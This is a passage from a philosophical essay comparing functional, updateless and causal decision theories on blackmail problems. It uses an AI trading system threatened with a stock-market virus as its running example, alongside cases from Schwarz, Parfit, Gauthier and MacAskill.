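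The argument is sound if the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and never errs. A real refuser then never receives a letter, so any refuser reading one must be simulated. But a researcher who predicts by proving something about the code, or by building a rough model of it, creates nobody who reads a letter. Hypothetical people don't read letters either, so Schwarz's reply seems right in those cases. The system has no causal reason to refuse, and FDT's case for refusing has to rest on logical dependence.

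### A creator who expected the system to pay

The researcher might have built the system herself, after working out that its program would pay. Her forecast then depends entirely on the system's reasoning, as it does when she analyses stolen code. Yet FDT can recommend paying, because if the system supposes that its procedure outputs "refuse", it must also suppose that she never built it.

Schwarz's example Procreation has the same feature. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows having one would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would quite possibly not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Schwarz concludes that people who follow FDT have much worse lives in this case than people who follow CDT.

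Let B be how much better things are by the trading system's own standards if it exists, ignoring the threat. If the researcher never errs, a system that outputs "pay" ends up with B − D, and one that outputs "refuse" gets 0 because nobody builds it. FDT recommends paying if B is greater than D. A system that expects to earn $500 million over its lifetime should pay the $100 million. If the system cares only about the company's balance, and the researcher built it only to empty the company's account, B is 0 and it should refuse.

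Suppose the researcher leaves out the virus and builds the system only if she expects it to send her $100 million once it is running, with no penalty if it doesn't. A causal reasoner keeps the money, because it already exists when it decides. An FDT agent sends the money, and would send any amount up to B. This makes the researcher more like the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker than a blackmailer, except that she offers creation instead of rescue. A creator who can predict an FDT agent can therefore take nearly everything the agent gains by existing.

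A reader of Schwarz's essay objected in 2019 that the Procreation case is impossible. If every ancestor reasoned the same way, each had a child only because he would otherwise not have existed himself. The first in the line had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of the others would exist. Schwarz answered that the case is possible because he had not meant the links between generations to be certain. He added that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

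Whether men who follow CDT do better than men who follow FDT depends on who is compared. Among men whose fathers followed FDT, those who follow CDT have better lives. But if the fathers had followed CDT too, they would probably have had no children, and a defender of FDT can include those unborn sons in the comparison. The trading system's case doesn't raise this problem, because the researcher isn't facing the system's choice and needn't follow FDT herself.

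Elsewhere in the essay, Schwarz suggests having the agent suppose only that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice. The two cases also differ on this approach. The son can stay childless, because his father would have done the same thing even if the son had been a different kind of person. The system still has a reason to pay, because the researcher would have found something different in the program if the system had been a refuser.

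### A threat among the first beliefs

A new AI might never receive a letter. If its programmers loaded it with a file of recent events that included the virus and the demand, it would believe in the threat from the start.

UDT therefore judges policies using beliefs that already include the virus. If it is certain of the virus, it remains certain when it conditions on any policy to which it assigns nonzero probability. Refusing then costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so UDT recommends paying. If the same news had arrived in a letter a moment later, UDT would have recommended refusing.

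The FDT formula can give a different answer, because an FDT agent intervenes on its output and recalculates whatever depends on it. If the system's beliefs represent the virus as a result of the researcher's forecast, the virus is absent when the system supposes that it refuses. If they include the virus as a bare fact unconnected to her forecast, the virus remains under that supposition, so the system pays. The way a programmer recorded the virus in a database may therefore make a difference of $100 million.

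UDT's problem remains even if the system is slightly less than certain of the threat. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure of the threat, gives itself a 50% chance of refusing, and believes that payers always receive threats. To be consistent, it must also believe that refusers receive threats 99.8% of the time, so it should pay. UDT would recommend refusing only if the system initially gave itself less than a 0.3% chance of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a related gap in EDT, whose formula doesn't specify how to construct consistent starting beliefs that include beliefs about the agent's own choices.

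Perhaps the system should use different starting beliefs from the ones it has. It could choose the policy that would have looked best if it had never read the file. But it would have to decide what else to ignore. If it also ignores how common blackmailers are, it can't tell whether refusing is a good policy, since that depends on whether it is more likely to meet blackmailers or people who reward payers.

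Another option is to choose whichever starting beliefs perform best. But "best" means best on average across possible situations, and an agent already needs starting beliefs to judge how likely each situation is. Clifton argues more generally, in a co-written essay, that requiring belief-forming or decision-making procedures to "perform well" gives little guidance about what to do.

Demski and colleagues consider agents that have limited time to think and so start with poorly worked-out beliefs. Under logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything. If the agent commits itself to whatever looks best according to those beliefs, its choices will be "basically arbitrary". They want an agent that ignores what it has learned only when it has a good reason to.

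One example is a variant of Counterfactual Mugging, a problem in which a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. In the variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and hand over the $10 when the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. So an agent should take evidence into account exactly when the predictor does.

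This principle gives a sensible answer when applied to the file of recent events. If the researcher worked out what the system would do on reading about a virus, and then decided whether to plant one, her reasoning didn't take the virus as given, so the system shouldn't either, and it should refuse. If she planted the virus without considering how the system would respond, the system should accept that the virus is there and pay. This application goes beyond what Demski and colleagues say, and they don't yet know how to build starting beliefs that would make an agent reason this way. A system that starts out certain of the virus can't reason this way, because it sees no connection between its policy and the chance of a threat.

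Their formalism does contain a possible way out. They count an agent's stored memory as part of what it observes, so the file would be an observation even though it was there from the start. For agents with limited time to think, they have the policy respond to the agent's whole state of belief. Starting out convinced of the virus would then be one of many situations the system might have been in, and it could choose a policy for all of them at once.

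To do that, the system would need probabilities for the different sets of beliefs it might have started with. Under logical induction, an agent has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements at any given time, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements they apply to. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished method by Sam Eisenstat for extending the agent's beliefs to such long statements. Even with that method, the system's choice would depend on the probability it gave to starting out with a belief in the virus, and that probability would also have to come from its starting beliefs.

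## Whether a good policy justifies a costly act

Suppose the new trading system knows that the researcher predicted its answer by working through its code, and that she is rarely wrong. Refusing is then the better policy, even though a system that refuses after she wrongly predicted it would pay loses $50 million more than one that pays. Defenders of FDT think the merits of the policy justify this loss. Philosophers were debating that kind of justification long before FDT existed, mostly in discussions of promises and nuclear deterrence.

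### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Obeying is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man has a drug that would make him temporarily insane. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him and he won't be able to call the police, so the robber will have less to gain from killing anyone.

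Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug. Once it takes effect, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit calls these acts irrational, even though taking the drug was rational. David Gauthier disagreed. He wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational even when it leaves the agent worse off. He held that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to be better off for having it, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition.

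Gauthier replied that the crazy acts do some good because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, yet it is still rational on Gauthier's view, which is hard to believe.

FDT gives no reason to burn the manuscripts, because the robber would leave whether or not they burned. Blackmail is different because the predictor forecasts the act that the agent is considering.

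Another of Parfit's examples is closer to blackmail. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Like a predictor's error, the lapse results in a threat against someone who was disposed to ignore it. He would lose almost nothing by giving in.

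Gauthier at first held that acting on a disposition is rational if the agent acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make their life go better. He accepted that the islander should therefore keep the coconut and die. He later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. The islander no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand over the coconut.

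Parfit answers with a case in which the islander would have died some time ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats. Acquiring the disposition therefore made his life go better, so under the revised principle he should keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit thinks it makes no sense to die for a disposition merely because it was once useful.

Gauthier could avoid this result by asking whether the disposition is in the agent's interests at the time of acting, but he would then lose his defence of keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement. Once the other side has done its part, someone who can break his word quickly and secretly is better off without the disposition, so this test would allow him to do so.

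Unlike the agents in this dispute, the new trading system didn't choose its disposition. If its code makes it a refuser, the company chose that. On Parfit's view, which still applies easily, the company was rational to build a refuser, but the refuser acts irrationally when it refuses. Gauthier's view fits less well, because the system can't defend its refusal as sticking to a choice it made earlier.

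### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, starts from a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each does better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crop ripens first needs help, and his neighbour will give it only if she expects him to help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, returning the favour would take work and bring him no benefit. He is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity. If he believes he will have no reason to help her, he can't sincerely assure her that he will, and he ends up harvesting alone.

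Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons and should compare whole courses of action. The best one he can choose is to sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help, and then help. Giving the assurance and then breaking it would be better still, but he can't plan that, because an assurance he planned to break wouldn't be sincere. Gauthier therefore considers helping rational, as part of the best plan available.

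Gauthier adds a condition that keeps the same reasoning from justifying a refusal to pay once a blackmailer has made a threat. As MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, acting on an intention is never rational if one expects this to leave one's life worse than if one had never had the intention. The farmer meets this condition because, even after returning the help, he is better off than if he had harvested alone. If the trading system refuses, it loses $150 million. If it had never been disposed to refuse, it would have paid and lost $100 million, so under Gauthier's 1994 test it should pay.

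*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, which defends FDT, applies the test to Parfit's Hitchhiker and Counterfactual Mugging. The table adds the two blackmail cases, on the assumption that the blackmailer's errors are rare enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

| Case | Following through | Never having been committed | Gauthier's test | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, now in the city | −$1,000 | Death in the desert | Pay the driver | Pay the driver |
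| Counterfactual Mugging, coin landed heads | −$10 | $0 | Keep the $10 | Hand over the $10 |
| Stock-market virus, refuser misread | −$150 million | −$100 million | Pay | Refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, refuser misread | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay | Refuse |

The hitchhiker's commitment saved his life, a benefit he can weigh against the $1,000. A refuser that the blackmailer misread has gained nothing from its commitment, because the commitment deterred blackmail only for other refusers, and would have done so for this one only if the blackmailer had read it correctly.

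An agent with a longer history might pass the test. Suppose a refuser has already deterred one demand for $100 million, and a researcher then misreads it and plants the virus. Refusing costs $150 million, but an agent that had never been disposed to refuse would by now have paid $200 million. To pass in Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser would need to have deterred at least 999 earlier demands. Parfit's objection to dying for a once-useful disposition applies to these agents, but not to a system that has existed for less than a second, which has deterred nobody and should pay.

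The test also makes blackmailers harder to deter. According to MacIntosh's summary, Gauthier holds that one can rationally intend to do something only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. An agent that accepts the test knows it should pay if a fallible blackmailer threatens it, so it can't rationally intend to refuse. A blackmailer who reads its code foresees the payment and sends the threat. The test saves $50 million for a refuser whom the blackmailer misreads, but it exposes every agent that follows it to demands for $100 million.

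Gauthier had earlier held a stronger view about nuclear deterrence, that if a threat is justified, carrying it out needs no further justification. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) sides with Gauthier against Gregory Kavka and David Lewis, who treated making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions. Gauthier's earlier view is close to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares list his 1994 paper among works with ideas like their own, but its test leads to the opposite advice from FDT's about a threat that has already been made.

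### Ruin or one dollar

Schwarz describes a case in which refusing to pay is far worse for the victim than paying. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react but not infallible, so she may blackmail even someone who follows FDT. The victim is certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers.

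Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. If the victim were the kind of person who refuses, the blackmailer would probably have left him alone, but Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant. She has already blackmailed him, and he can't change that now. Schwarz accepts that defenders of FDT find paying irrational, and that neither side can show the other to be wrong from premises they share.

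In 2022 a reader objected that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer errs often enough. Schwarz agreed that it may, but replied that FDT still recommends refusing some blackmailers who are highly reliable but not perfect. Both points are correct, and the rule eL < hD shows how reliable the blackmailer must be for FDT to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, she must threaten refusers less than one hundred-thousandth as often as she threatens payers.

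It would be odd for such a careful blackmailer to ask for $1. She has reason to be careful only if a refusal would cost her a lot, and then $1 is hardly worth the risk. If a refusal costs her $1,000, she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment. If it costs her one cent, she gains on average by threatening anyone with more than a 1% chance of paying, so she would threaten many people who refuse, and FDT would recommend paying her. Schwarz can stipulate an unusual blackmailer, but the feeling that one should obviously pay $1 may come partly from imagining an ordinary one.

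Another reader argued in 2019 that the blackmail case in which FDT does worse is logically impossible. A blackmailer who always predicts correctly never threatens a refuser, so anyone who has received a threat can be certain that he will not refuse. This argument works for a perfect predictor, but not for one who threatens one refuser in a million. Out of a billion refusers, a thousand would then receive a threat, and their position is not contradictory. Schwarz replied that he had meant this kind of case all along.

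Those thousand refusers are real, which also weakens the suggestion by the LessWrong user dxu that the person reading the letter may be only hypothetical. This reply relies on a broader claim that in some problems an outcome depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never occurs. Schwarz thinks he understands the claim but doesn't see why it should matter to rational choice. He believes that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right in it, and he found no argument against this in dxu's comment.

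### Whether refusers do better

The main argument for refusing is that refusers lose less, but whether they do depends on whether one counts all refusers or only those who are threatened. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail examines a million agents disposed to pay and a million disposed to refuse. She threatens all the payers and, at an error rate of 0.0009, 900 of the refusers.

| | Disposed to pay | Disposed to refuse |
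|---|---|---|
| Agents that receive a threat | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Average loss, whole group | $1,000 | $900 |
| Average loss, agents that receive a threat | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Schwarz accepts that, across whole populations, purely selfish agents often do better with FDT than with CDT, and that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should take that into account. But he would judge a decision theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, rather than by average success in a population. By that test, selfish agents generally do better with CDT. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

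Comparing payers with refusers only after a threat has arrived leaves out the threats that refusing deters, just as judging a vaccine only by people who caught the disease leaves out the infections it prevented. But a causal reasoner regards an agent that has received a threat as being like a patient who already has the disease and so gains nothing from the vaccine's power to prevent it.

Defenders of CDT can also say that, whatever the blackmailer forecast, paying leaves an agent that has received her letter better off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that it varies the act while holding the forecast fixed, which is how CDT compares options. If the forecast varies with the act, they say, the same sort of argument favours FDT. They therefore prefer to judge theories by how much agents achieve in practice. But as the table shows, that standard isn't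 neutral either, because one must choose whether to average over all agents or only those who received a threat.

Even if refusers do better by the right measure, that alone doesn't show that refusing is rational. Gauthier once argued that, by the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should give up that theory and believe his, because they would be better off if they did. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument can't support Gauthier's theory. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what to believe carry no weight.

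CDT similarly recommends that programmers build agents that refuse, and Kagan's objection means this recommendation is no evidence for FDT. Parfit adds that the benefits of holding a belief are a practical reason to acquire it but don't make it more likely to be true.

A defender of FDT can reply that a theory of rational choice, unlike a theory about planets, is supposed to help agents get what they want, so a correct theory may just be one that does this well. This is a reasonable answer to Parfit's general point, but it makes the choice between the last two rows of the table even more important.

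### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best everywhere, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever that person's reasons. It would be unfair if she scanned people's brains and punished those who followed CDT.

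Schwarz objects that this leaves "depends" undefined. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. He can vaguely see a reading under which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he calls it peculiar and "tailored to FDT".

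Yudkowsky and Soares recognize part of the difficulty. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might not. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself, but they have no general method for adapting a problem designed for one theory to another.

A case that Schwarz worked out with a reader in 2020 shows how much depends on whether a good policy justifies a costly act. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, though she can't punish him if he refuses. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him only $10. FDT recommends returning the $9, because $11 is more than $10. Fred ends up with $11 if he follows FDT and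 $20 if he follows CDT.

The reader called this fair because Alice gives Fred the same amount whichever theory he follows. But if we adapt the case to a Fred who follows CDT, so that Alice works out what CDT recommends, she gives him $10 and he ends up with $1 less than the Fred who follows FDT. Which theory does better therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps Alice's method fixed or adapts it to the agent.

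The new trading system's problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard if the researcher worked out from its code whether it would pay and acted only on that, regardless of why it would pay. A causal reasoner would call the problem unfair because the virus was there before the system did anything. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of complaint by distinguishing an agent's action, which it controls, from its decision procedure, which it may not. That distinction is weak for a deterministic program in its first second, since its procedure and the letter together determine what it does.

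Calling the problem fair doesn't settle whether a refuser whom the researcher has misread should refuse. When the researcher can make mistakes, she may leave one refuser alone and cost another $150 million, even though both behave identically. Their outcomes don't depend only on their behaviour, so on a strict reading the problem isn't fair and the claim about FDT doesn't cover it. The claim covers it only if fairness concerns average outcomes, and the two sides disagree about whether averages should guide an agent that already has the letter.

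### Bomb and the ransomware attack

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb, which removes the threatener's motive. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that would kill her painfully. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in Left only if he expected her to take Right. His error rate is one in a trillion trillion. He left a note saying that he expected her to take Right and so put the bomb in Left.

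For the note to be informative, the predictor must have forecast what she would do on reading it. FDT then recommends taking Left, because a procedure that outputs "Left" almost always finds an empty box and saves the $100 that a procedure that outputs "Right" almost always pays. FDT would recommend Right only if death were worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill considers this a decisive objection. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees in a recent case against FDT, and also argues that it is hard to say when two algorithms are the same and points out that few academic decision theorists accept the theory.

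FDT tells her to take the bomb only if she is extremely confident in the predictor. If she values her life at $10 million, FDT recommends Right once she originally gave more than a one in 100,000 chance to his planting the bomb whatever she would do. People could rarely be that sure of anyone's methods, so FDT would seldom tell a real person to take the bomb. The objection still stands in principle, because MacAskill can stipulate that she is sure.

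The proposal for pragmatic FDT recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data. The company can then pay $100 to get it back or refuse and suffer a large loss. If it refuses, the extortionist has wasted his effort and risks trouble with the police, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. Once in a trillion trillion times, he attacks a company that refuses. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left when the bomb is there.

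The recasting gives the predictor a motive. In Bomb, it is hard to see why anyone would endanger people who would take Right and spare those who would take Left. An extortionist spares refusers because attacking them costs him money. The refuser's rare loss then looks like the downside of a policy that usually works. The proposal compares this to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers make fairer offers because they expect responders to reject bad ones.

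But the extortionist's costs don't change the company's payoffs. Once he has encrypted its data, refusing is still much worse than paying, just as taking Left is much worse than taking Right once the bomb is there. The comparison with game theory doesn't show that refusing is rational either. In the standard analysis of the Ultimatum Game, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it once it has been made gains nothing.

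Refusing to pay may also seem justified in the ransomware case because real companies expect more attacks, which a reputation for refusing can prevent. That benefit is a reason to refuse under CDT too. Schwarz's $1 case and Bomb both exclude it, so a fair comparison would have to exclude it from the ransomware case too.

The verdict in Bomb is also easier to accept if we don't call taking Left rational. Someone who takes Left could be keeping a commitment that her earlier self made, or would have made if she had thought of it, as an honourable person keeps a ruinous promise. This is close to Parfit's view, since we can praise her commitment without claiming that the act is in her interest. This defence doesn't help much with the new trading system, which has no earlier self whose commitments it could keep.

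### An agent that hates giving in

Schwarz suspects that much of the case for FDT depends on too simple a picture of what people want. A reader told him that people often face situations like Newcomb's problem, because others reward those they judge trustworthy. He agreed that such problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But people also care about integrity, each other, and punishing those who make unfair offers.

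Schwarz therefore suggests another way to build an agent that refuses. In his own blackmail story, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and could demand hush money. If Donald would rather ruin them both than pay, CDT recommends refusing, and if Stormy knows this, she has no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it would hardly ever face that problem.

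How strong would the dislike of giving in have to be? Let g be the amount of money the agent would sacrifice to avoid having yielded. Paying then costs it D + g and refusing costs L, so CDT recommends refusing if

g > L − D.

g must be above $50 million in the virus case and above $999,000 in Mechanical Blackmail. In Schwarz's $1 case, where ruin counts as a $100,000 loss, g must be above $99,999, so someone who refuses to pay must hate yielding almost as much as he fears ruin.

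These minimum values are enough only if the demand stays the same. Suppose the trading system has a g of $60 million. It would refuse to pay $100 million, since paying would count as a loss of $160 million. But a researcher who reads its code can demand $89 million instead, and the system will pay because that counts as a loss of only $149 million. To refuse every demand backed by this virus, the system needs a g of at least $150 million, and a more destructive virus would require a larger g.

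The agent's exact preferences also matter. If it dislikes yielding, a threat always leaves it worse off. But if it enjoys hurting blackmailers, as Donald seems to, and values this at more than L, it does better with a threat than without one and may try to provoke one.

Within these limits, the approach works well for an AI that a researcher examined before it first ran. If the AI's original code included a dislike of giving in, she found it and predicted that the AI would refuse to pay. The AI still chooses by ordinary causal decision theory, so no one has to say what would be true if a computation had a different output.

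The preference against yielding is also stable, whereas a causal reasoner with only an instruction to refuse would delete it once a threat arrived. A system that hates yielding judges any change to its code by its present preferences, so it keeps the dislike because it foresees that it would yield without it. It refuses even a blackmailer who relied on an old copy of its code. An ordinary causal reasoner would pay in that case, even after modifying itself.

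A system that simply dislikes yielding refuses to pay regardless of how the threatener made her forecast. If the researcher planted the virus because forty-nine of fifty other systems had paid, FDT recommends paying her $100 million, but this system refuses and loses $150 million. The designers could make it dislike yielding only to people who forecast its own reasoning, but it would then have to identify those people, which is also the hard part for an agent that follows FDT.

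The reader who objected to the $1 case in 2022 also made a more basic argument, that decision theories should pass tests in which the goal is fixed and only the strategy varies. If the designer may change the goal whenever a theory gives a bad result, the tests can't show that any theory is wrong. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his essay.

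The reader is right that changing an agent's preferences doesn't tell us what it should have done with its old ones. If the new trading system cares only about money, CDT still recommends paying. At that point, the system has no more reason to give itself a dislike of giving in than to install a patch that makes it refuse. The suggestion does help the company, which can write the dislike into the code before anyone reads it. If the researcher then misreads the system and plants the virus anyway, the company loses $150 million, as it would with a system that follows FDT. But the system with the dislike has no reason for regret, because it would rather lose the money than give in.

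## When the threatener has committed itself too

Every argument for refusing so far has relied on the threatener leaving an agent alone if she predicts it will refuse. But she may have made a commitment of her own. Suppose that a year before anyone wrote the new trading system's code, the researcher bound herself to plant her virus against the next such system, whatever she predicted about it. She can still read the code and correctly predict that the system will refuse, but her prediction no longer affects what she does.

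### How common committed threateners have to be

A threatener is committed if she makes her threat whatever she predicts, and responsive if she threatens only agents she correctly predicts will pay. Let r be the share of committed threateners among those an agent might meet. As before, D is the demand and L is the loss from refusing.

| Policy | Committed threatener (r) | Responsive threatener (1 − r) | Average loss |
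|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | D | D | D |
| Refuse | L | 0 | rL |

Refusing is the better policy if rL < D, that is, if

r < D/L.

This is the earlier threshold for an agent that doesn't know how a forecast was made, with r in place of 1 − q. The threshold is 2/3 with the virus and 0.001 in Mechanical Blackmail, where one committed blackmailer in 500 is therefore enough to make paying the better policy. The other 499 then collect $1,000 each from the agent as well.

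Like q, r has to be the agent's estimate from before any letter came, because a refuser hears only from committed threateners.

A committed threatener is the counterpart of Omicron, a character in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Omicron offers the two boxes of Newcomb's problem but puts the million in regardless of what she expects the agent to do. An agent that follows FDT or UDT takes both boxes, because the million doesn't depend on its choice. The essay also notes that such an agent's behaviour depends on the mix of opponents it expects, so it may treat the same opponent differently when it thinks it could have met others.

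### Whether paying makes them more common

The formula treats r as fixed, but threateners may commit because they expect to gain from it. A responsive threatener collects D from every payer and loses nothing on refusers. A committed one also collects D from every payer, but loses C, the cost of carrying out her threat, on every refuser. If her targets would behave the same way in either case, committing can only cost her money. She has a reason to commit if she can't get good forecasts, or if her commitment makes targets pay who would otherwise refuse.

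An agent supplies that second motive if it pays committed threateners and refuses everyone else. If r stayed fixed, this policy would look ideal, because it would cost only rD. But r should rise, because the policy gives threateners D for committing and nothing for staying responsive. Once they have all committed, the agent loses D every time, just as it would if it paid everyone.

Refusing every threatener has the opposite effect. A committed threatener loses money unless at least a fraction C/(C + D) of her targets pay, which is 60% in the virus case and 99.9% in Mechanical Blackmail. People who see her lose money have a reason not to copy her.

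For the new trading system, part of this is the ordinary argument from reputation, which a causal reasoner also accepts. The other part is that the researcher may have committed a year ago because she had worked out that systems of this kind would give in to a committed threatener. If so, her commitment depended on an earlier forecast of the system's reasoning, which FDT treats like any other. The r in the formula should therefore count only threateners who would have committed even if they had expected such systems to refuse.

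An agent can also pay only some of the time. A responsive threatener stays away if the chance of payment is below that same C/(C + D), so an agent can deter her while paying quite often. Suppose the target in Mechanical Blackmail pays with probability 0.998. A blackmailer gains $998 on average from payments and loses $2,000 on average from refusals, so a responsive one doesn't start her program. Against a committed one, the agent loses $2,998 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if it always refuses. This policy beats always paying as long as the share of blackmailers who are committed is below about a third, up from one in a thousand for always refusing. With the virus, paying 59% of the time raises that limit from 2/3 to about 0.83.

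The threatener must not be able to foresee the random draw. If she can, she will threaten the agent exactly when it is going to pay. A deterministic program would need a source of randomness outside its code, such as noisy hardware.

Some threateners might commit to a threat even against agents that firmly refuse to give in. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. He adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. One player can then threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates and lets the threatener defect. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, which can't respond, so an agent that would give in should behave like a rock instead. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms.

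The reply on the same page comes from an imagined threatener who does nuke rocks. She wants her other victims to see that turning into a rock won't save them, and she accepts an occasional loss of 100 to show them. She nukes anyone who doesn't surrender, whatever their algorithm, so she doesn't clearly fall under Yudkowsky's exception. Her motive is ordinary, but it lasts only while most of her victims pay. With the figures from the virus case, she loses money once more than 40% of them are rocks.

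### The Baron and the Countess

Yudkowsky proposed a model of blackmail in which the threatener wins by committing. In a story that illustrates it, a Baron and a Countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 units of utility if it were exposed. The Baron wants 10 units from the Countess for his silence. He has four tactics, and for each one he works out what she would do if she knew he had adopted it.

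| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: reveal the affair unless she pays | Pay | 10 | −10 |
| Anti-blackmail: reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth: reveal it whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Not a word: never reveal it | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

The Baron chooses blackmail, and the Countess pays. Exposure would hurt him as much as her, but this doesn't matter if he can really commit himself, because he never has to carry out the threat. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, and he would lose nothing as long as she pays.

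The Baron wins because he compares his tactics by how his victim would respond, while she treats his tactic as fixed and chooses her best response. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. Omega has it in Newcomb's problem, where the chooser has to accept Omega's rule for filling the boxes. Two people can't both have it over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while the other was still adjusting it.

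The model shows only that a Countess who takes the Baron's tactic as given has to pay. If the Baron knows that she would refuse whatever he did, blackmailing her would leave him 100 worse off, so he keeps quiet. Her brother, the Archduke, could also help by promising to shoot the Baron if he either blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the Archduke holds the vantage over the Baron, the Baron says nothing.

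Readers of the story disagreed about whether whoever commits first wins. On one view, a commitment by the Countess is worthless once she has learned that the Baron has bound himself, because she can then expect exposure if she refuses. She would have had to commit, and let him know, before he made his threat, so the fact that he threatens her shows that she didn't.

The opposing view is that when agents can predict each other, it doesn't matter who commits first. The Countess's program already determines how she will respond to anything she learns, including that the Baron has committed himself. If she makes a commitment of her own, she only reveals what her program was going to do anyway. If the program refuses anyone who committed because they expected her to give in, a Baron who reads it will see that committing is useless, even if she has not yet thought about blackmail.

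The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The defender of "first wins" explained that the relevant time is when each party learns of the other's commitment, and agreed that the date makes no difference to someone whose policy already covers such cases. Dates still matter a little to real reasoners, because the Baron can't bind himself to a plan until he has worked it out.

The better test seems to be whether the Baron's commitment depended on what he expected her to do. If it did, her policy of refusing could have prevented it, however early he made it. If he committed without considering her, no policy of hers could have stopped him.

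But the Baron can have a stubborn program too. It might threaten everyone, even people who refuse to pay blackmailers who committed to their threats in the hope of being paid. When he uses it against the Countess's program, she refuses, he reveals the affair, and both lose 100. Abstract reasoning about commitment can't settle which of them should give way, because either side can use any argument for ignoring the other's commitments.

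### The number-picking game

The ability to predict an opponent can even be a handicap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, between a human and an agent that can simulate her completely. The agent uses the proof-searching version of UDT. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

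The human doesn't understand UDT in detail but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9.

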